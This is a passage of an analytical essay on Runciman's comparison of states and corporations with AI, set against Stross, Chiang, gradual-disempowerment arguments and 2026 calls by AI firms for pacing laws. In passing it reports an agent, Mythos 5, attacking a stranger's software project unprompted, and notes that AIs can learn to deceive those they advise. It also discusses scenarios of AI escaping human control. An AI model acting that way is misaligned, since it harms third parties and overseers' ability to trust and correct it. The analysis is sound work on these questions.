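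Lewis-Kraus also writes that Runciman compares the state to a general AI, which can serve many purposes, and the corporation to a narrow one built for a particular job. Lewis-Kraus gives no quotation for this, and the comparison is hard to reconcile with Runciman's first chapter, where he decides that the state is not exactly an AI of any sort. It makes sense if it refers only to the range of tasks each can do, since a state can take on almost any task. Even then it fits companies only loosely, because many change their business when another pays better.

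### The First Singularity

Runciman thinks that the singularity that futurists expect from AI has already happened once, without computers. After stagnating for millennia, economic growth exploded in the past two centuries, and life expectancy more than doubled. Education, leisure and entertainment, once limited to an elite, became widely available. Runciman calls this the *First Singularity*. He claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" it, and acknowledges that others credit science, industry, capitalism or luck.

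Runciman does explain how the machines helped. An impersonal state can borrow and plan over periods longer than a human life, and it keeps working when presidents change. It can also survive failure. Runciman told Lewis that the American state wasted more money in the Second World War than any organisation in history, on ships that sank and aircraft that fell down, and that the internet came out of that war and the Cold War. A company's directors would have lost their jobs for such waste, but a state has taxpayers to bail it out.

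The same capacities produced world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental ruin. Runciman mentions all three in his introduction, but Eagleton thinks he hasn't reckoned with them. Eagleton asks whether the "we" who handed over control includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, and calls the process "a smash-and-grab". This is a serious objection to a book that describes the state as a machine whose human parts "join in willingly". Hobbes's answer, in chapter 20, is that a conquered people who submit to save their lives have authorised their conqueror as fully as if they had chosen him, though not many people would accept that argument now.

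Eagleton is less convincing when he complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it for anything collective. Eagleton quotes Runciman's remark that crowds "form and disperse naturally", like herds or rainstorms. A crowd is collective, but Runciman plainly doesn't consider it artificial. It lacks a settled way of reaching decisions that count as its own.

The political theorist Lea Ypi raised a different problem on a podcast about the book. Lewis-Kraus reports that she reminded Runciman that today's states and companies are not the only possible ways of living together. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow had made a similar argument in *The Dawn of Everything*, and Runciman replies to it in a long footnote. Ypi's point counts against one of his firmest statements, which Eagleton quotes: "We get to choose between an imperfect state or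 no state at all." The gains of the last two centuries show that modern institutions did better than what came before them, but not how they compare with ones that nobody has tried on that scale.

Runciman does think people can redesign what they have. Asked about climate change, he told Lewis that 100 corporations are directly or indirectly responsible for about 70% of carbon emissions, by one estimate whose accuracy he wasn't sure of. He said rewiring those companies would be easier than changing everybody's habits, though "very, very political".

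### Machines that no longer need people

Runciman's main warning is about an alliance between the old machines, states and corporations, and the new ones, AIs. States and corporations have always remained partly human because they have needed people to do the work. He asks what happens if AI changes that, and if all three begin to cooperate without taking human beings into account.

In *The end of work*, an extract from the book, Runciman compares people with horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1908, when the first Model T Ford appeared, to 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people have a say in the organisations that may replace them, and Runciman advises them to use it.

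OpenAI's board had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, when Runciman spoke to Lewis. Runciman took the news as proof that an organisation's internal rules matter as much as the brains of the people in it. He said it was "a bit like him being fired by Chat GPT". Within days Altman was back, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The company couldn't do without them, so the board's formal authority wasn't enough to keep him out. A company that could run on software would have had less reason to take him back.

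Runciman worries more about war. He described nuclear deterrence to Lewis as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, and so might a state that lets the other side know a machine will launch its nuclear weapons. He said that the AI arms race between China and America rests on this reasoning, but offered no evidence that either government had accepted it for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The agreement is not binding, but it goes against his prediction.

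He also told Lewis that people would blame a nuclear war on a madman, when the real cause would be the bureaucratic structures that make the button work. Two years later, he gave individuals more weight. In a London Review of Books essay on falling birth rates and nuclear weapons, which mc excerpts in *Are we doomed?*, he wrote of a dying species whose future is in the trembling hands of "the old men who run the show".

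### Answers and decisions

One of Runciman's few pieces of practical advice is to let machines give answers but not take decisions. The distinction comes from his reading of Hobbes. A smartphone solves problems, he writes, but the Leviathan is more like a set of dice, which may not give the right answer but does settle the matter. Hobbes himself separates answers from decisions in chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, where he contrasts counsel, which a person is free to ignore, with command, which must be obeyed because of who gave it.

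In tennis, an answer easily becomes a decision. Whether a ball landed in or out has a right answer, and cameras are more reliable than people at finding it. In the extract, Runciman notes that Wimbledon had kept its human line judges, in part because they looked good on grass. Wimbledon replaced them with an electronic system in 2025. The system's answer now normally stands as the decision, and few players mind, because the question is narrow and everyone accepts what counts as correct. Whether to go to war is a broader question, and people don't agree on what would count as a correct answer.

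Lewis-Kraus objects that the line between an answer and a decision is blurry, and that one can quickly lead to the other. He recalls the officers who declined to start a nuclear exchange during the Cold War, and wonders whether they would have resisted a state that relied on a machine's advice. He also points out that AIs can learn to deceive, so even an adviser with no power might steer the person it advises.

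Runciman's objection has become stronger since 2023, because AI agents now take actions as well as answer questions. When someone asks an agent for a result, the agent chooses the steps, and each step is a small decision. Mythos 5, for instance, attacked a stranger's software project although nobody had told it to. To follow his advice, an institution would have to specify which steps an agent may take without asking, and make sure somebody can stop it in time.

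Lawmaking is a harder case, because the machine supplies an answer but people still formally make the decision. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that an act of the British parliament contains text written by a large language model. In April 2025, officials who work on AI in government read that the United Arab Emirates planned to be the first country to use AI to write laws. They were tempted to reply that Britain had already done so, but decided to keep quiet. Parliament still had to pass the act, but its members can hardly take special care over a machine's wording if nobody tells them which words it wrote.

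In a passage that Eagleton quotes, Runciman expects that giving AI more political power would bring "better answers" but "worse accountability", and that giving the public more power would do the reverse. Eagleton reads this as distrust of ordinary people. Hobbes would have found the choice easy, since he cared less about whether the sovereign was right than about whether everyone knew who the sovereign was. The British officials fail even that modest test, because their silence keeps people from knowing who, or what, wrote part of the law.

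## How does Runciman's version differ, and does it stand up better?

Runciman differs from Stross and Chiang mainly in counting the state among the machines and in focusing more on what the machines can do than on their goals. His version stands up better to the usual objections, partly because he claims less about how AI itself will behave.

| | Stross | Chiang | Runciman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the existing machine? | The company | Unchecked capitalism and its companies | The state and the company |
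| Does it think? | It works like a rule-based AI but has no mind | Its people can think, but gain nothing by questioning the plan | It acts on a superhuman scale but is no cleverer than its members |
| What does it pursue? | Revenue, a line of business, its bosses' desires | Growth and monopoly | Whatever the people and rules in charge decide |
| What good has it done? | Useful products, such as airliners | Hardly discussed | Longer, richer and healthier lives |
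| Is digital AI a danger in itself? | Mainly as a tool of companies, though fast AIs could outrun the law | He sees little reason to think so | Yes, especially in alliance with states and companies |
| Who should restrain the machine? | Governments, if companies haven't captured them | Companies themselves, with help from government and alert citizens | Citizens, by redesigning states and companies and choosing between them |

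### When government is one of the machines

Stross wanted governments to restrain companies, although he thought companies had captured many of them. Chiang's example of Denmark also depends on a government that is both strong and on the public's side. For Runciman, asking the state to control companies means using one artificial agent to control another, and the state may be the more dangerous of the two. He writes that if the world ends, "it won't really be us who did it", but states and corporations. An analogy that covers only companies leaves out states, which own the nuclear weapons.

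*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how a helpful state might stop being one. It argues that governments serve their citizens tolerably well largely because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Danes, for example, can insist on good public services partly because they pay for them. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, a government might tax the AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. People might live comfortably, but they would depend on the government for money when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people would rely more on the state to fix a problem in the economy just as the state had less reason to listen to them.

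The same argument weakens Runciman's claim that modern institutions can work almost anywhere, whoever runs them. South Korea was one of his examples, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that its people mattered a great deal, because its autocratic rulers needed educated workers and the investment in schooling helped bring about democracy two generations later. If they are right, a copied constitution will work much less well in a country whose government doesn't need its people.

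### Goals and the power to act

Stross's analogy depends on companies' goals. A company that seeks revenue above all will predictably lobby for favourable laws and push its costs onto other people. Runciman's analogy doesn't require a particular goal, since the same state can run a vaccination campaign under one government and start a war under the next. This lets him explain the good that states and companies have done, which Stross and Chiang mostly leave out. But it also makes his theory worse at prediction, because a state's ability to act on a superhuman scale doesn't determine what it will do.

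It is also hard to separate acting from thinking as cleanly as Runciman does. The philosopher Christian List, who developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit, sets a higher standard for agents. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises it, an intentional agent has some representation of how things are and how it would like them to be, and acts on both. By that standard, a state that raises taxes because it is short of money is doing some very basic thinking.

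Runciman is wary of saying that groups have minds, because people have so often used the idea to silence individuals who disagree. But a group can hold a view that most of its members reject without having a mysterious group mind. Imagine three directors who will buy a rival firm only if its product works and its price is fair. Ann thinks both are true. Bob thinks the product works but the price is too high, and Carol thinks the price is fair but the product doesn't work. If they vote on the purchase, it fails by two to one. If they instead vote on each condition separately and buy the firm if both pass, each passes by two to one, and the company buys the firm even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

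The example counts against the view that a group's decisions only add up what its members want. It hardly weakens Runciman's main claim, because the board has reached a conclusion of its own without becoming any cleverer than Ann, Bob or Carol.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies a similar test to machines. A system has free will, in his sense, if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through its own beliefs and aims. The test is whether treating the system as a chooser explains its behaviour well. It doesn't matter that its parts are mindless, since human cells are mindless too.

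This supports Stross and Runciman's shared idea that something can be an agent without having a mind like ours. But many things could pass the test. A dog and a central bank are both agents in roughly this sense, and nobody would study one to predict how the other will behave.

### People can refuse

A common objection to all three writers is that corporations are made up of people. An employee can resign, leak a document or talk the boss out of a bad idea, but nothing inside a paperclip maximiser would do the same.

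Stross answers that companies can replace people like cells. That is true of many workers, but much less true of the people who build AI. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of researchers at OpenAI and other leading companies who openly challenge their executives. The companies need these specialists to make better models, so any agreement they reach with Washington or with one another also has to satisfy their own scientists. Chiang's answer holds up better because he said that people in companies had little to gain by objecting, and never denied that they could.

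Runciman can accept the objection, since his main warning is about what happens when states and corporations no longer need people. Scott Alexander described the commercial side of this in 2016, in *Ascended Economy?* He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each step makes commercial sense, but by the end no people are left who could refuse. Regulating such a company would mean solving the alignment problem. Alexander didn't expect this to happen,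 because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone could build a whole economy around it.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to government. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. An automated force would remove that check. Nobody has to plan the change, because companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. The economy is still far from doing without people. By the paper's figures, workers receive about 60% of America's national income, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

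*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption, but so far it has. The scenarios also assume that institutions will hand over the work to AI, which looks less certain, at least at the top. OpenAI's researchers are still hard to overrule three years after its staff won Sam Altman's return.

### How clever is a company?

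Thousands of people can work on separate parts of a Boeing airliner, but many problems don't divide up like that. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with the help of strong young players. Choosing a company's overall strategy is more like playing chess than building an airliner, and the result may well be worse than what its cleverest employee would have chosen.

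AISafety.info compares companies with Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. The first thinks much faster than people, the second combines many minds, and the third thinks better thoughts. Companies come closest to the second, although Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any existing group. A company can't think faster than its staff or have an idea that no human could have. A digital AI might do both, and could also copy itself.

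This is a serious problem for Stross, who uses corporations as a guide to AI. When he calls them "slow", he acknowledges the difference in speed but not the difference in quality of thought.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, tested the standard argument for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI" with "corporation". In her version, corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and are far more capable than any individual, so we should expect them to take control of the future or destroy us. Few people do. Grace anticipated the reply that corporations are made of humans, aren't clever enough or aren't coherent enough. If so, she wrote, the argument about AI has to mention those differences.

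People who fear AI can do that quite easily, because an AI might have no humans inside it and think far better than a company. So Grace's argument works best as a reason to ask for a fuller explanation. She did not conclude that AI was safe, and called existential risk from it a reasonable concern. Her test also looks less reassuring if it includes states, which have not destroyed humanity either but, as Runciman says, have the power to do it.

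Runciman is less exposed on this point because he never claims that states or companies are superintelligent. Grace even gives him some support by describing what amounts to superagency, though she doesn't use the term. She argues that people owe most of their power to shared knowledge and coordination, and much less to individual brilliance. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive.

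But superagency is little guide to a world in which the machines are also intelligent. There could be 100,000 copies of an AI as able as von Neumann, and Grace herself guessed that AI systems would coordinate better than people do. Runciman's history contains no case of a superagent that could outthink everyone who built it. Fools could safely operate Hobbes's machine partly because it had no clever plans of its own.

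### What a likeness can prove

Even a perfect likeness between companies and AI would not show how AI will behave. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers made the comparison before any of the three. Kuipers (2012) called corporations "artificial creatures" that already take part in society as intelligent agents, and thought the risk of robots taking over was very small. The first claim does not support the second, and Chiang's essay has the same weakness, as Alexander's example of fusion and the stars showed.

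An analogy can support a prediction when the same cause operates in both cases. Stross points to one such cause, instrumental goals, which a brewery and a program may share. This is a good reason to expect some AI systems to seek resources, but it doesn't help us estimate how many will or how hard they will be to stop.

Runciman's argument relies less on likeness than Stross's or Chiang's. States and corporations are also what he calls the "begetters" of AI. They paid for it, own it, and will compete to control it. This would be true even if AI resembled nothing before it, and it gives him a sound reason to study governments and companies.

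Runciman's fear of an alliance between states, corporations and AI is less convincing, because it rests on the idea that all three "may have more in common with each other than they do with us". Having a lot in common doesn't guarantee cooperation. Britain and Germany were both states, and they went to war in 1914. Kulveit and colleagues offer a better reason to worry, which is that each institution gains something by replacing people, whether or not it has anything in common with AI.

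### Companies that ask for a speed limit

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked for limits on their own industry. The expectations below are inferences from accounts that Stross, Chiang and Runciman set out years earlier, not statements they have made about this case.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom" and that companies had to slow down. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation for compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how quickly AI may be used to build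 better AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, and giving government the authority to block training or releases.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He said the rules would impose fixed costs that big labs could afford but makers of small custom models could not.

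If Stross is right, we should expect what Sacks alleges, because companies seek favourable laws and established ones gain from barriers to newcomers. The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. An audit costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one. But having to wait before using a frontier model to build its successor doesn't burden a start-up that has no frontier model, and a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to start by offering it the power to stop the company's main product.

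Anthropic also announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise doesn't settle the question, because investors may have thought that restraint was good for business, in which case Stross's revenue-seeking company would choose it too. That would be a problem for his theory, since it could then explain both a company that fights regulation and one that asks for it.

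Chiang's account has more trouble explaining Amodei, who seems to have the insight Chiang found missing in companies. Amodei even claims the market can reward it. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those firms then become much more interested in those practices. But Chiang would expect competition to limit what any company does with its insight, and there is good evidence that it does. Anthropic has imposed a wait on itself, but it lasts only 14 days, a fraction of what Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

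The political communication scholar Dave Karpf is harsher. In September, he pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. But the fears in this case are about more than capitalism. A Danish welfare state would not remove the danger that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI described when they warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

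Runciman starts from Hobbes, whose argument closely fits the companies' request. Hobbes's people would all be safer if everyone laid down their weapons, but none of them dares to go first, so they set up a ruler who can force them all to. Amodei gives nearly the same reason for wanting legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

The state's behaviour fits Runciman's account badly. He expects states and corporations to fight for control of AI, yet here the companies were offering control and the government was reluctant to take it. The White House settled for a voluntary accord at the end of September, and by December there were still no new laws. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, some public officials even called on the labs to agree a pacing framework among themselves, because AI was likely to move faster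 than government could.

Rivalry between states explains part of this reluctance, and Runciman's argument is stronger here. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, but there is no Leviathan above the states to enforce one.

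Kulveit and colleagues had expected AI companies to resist some forms of regulation to protect future profits, which is also hard to reconcile with these events. Their broader argument holds up better because it draws attention to the people the companies still need. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe the companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether. Employees who object have influence as long as the companies can't build the next model without them. Amodei's proposed wait would slow the process that could make them dispensable.
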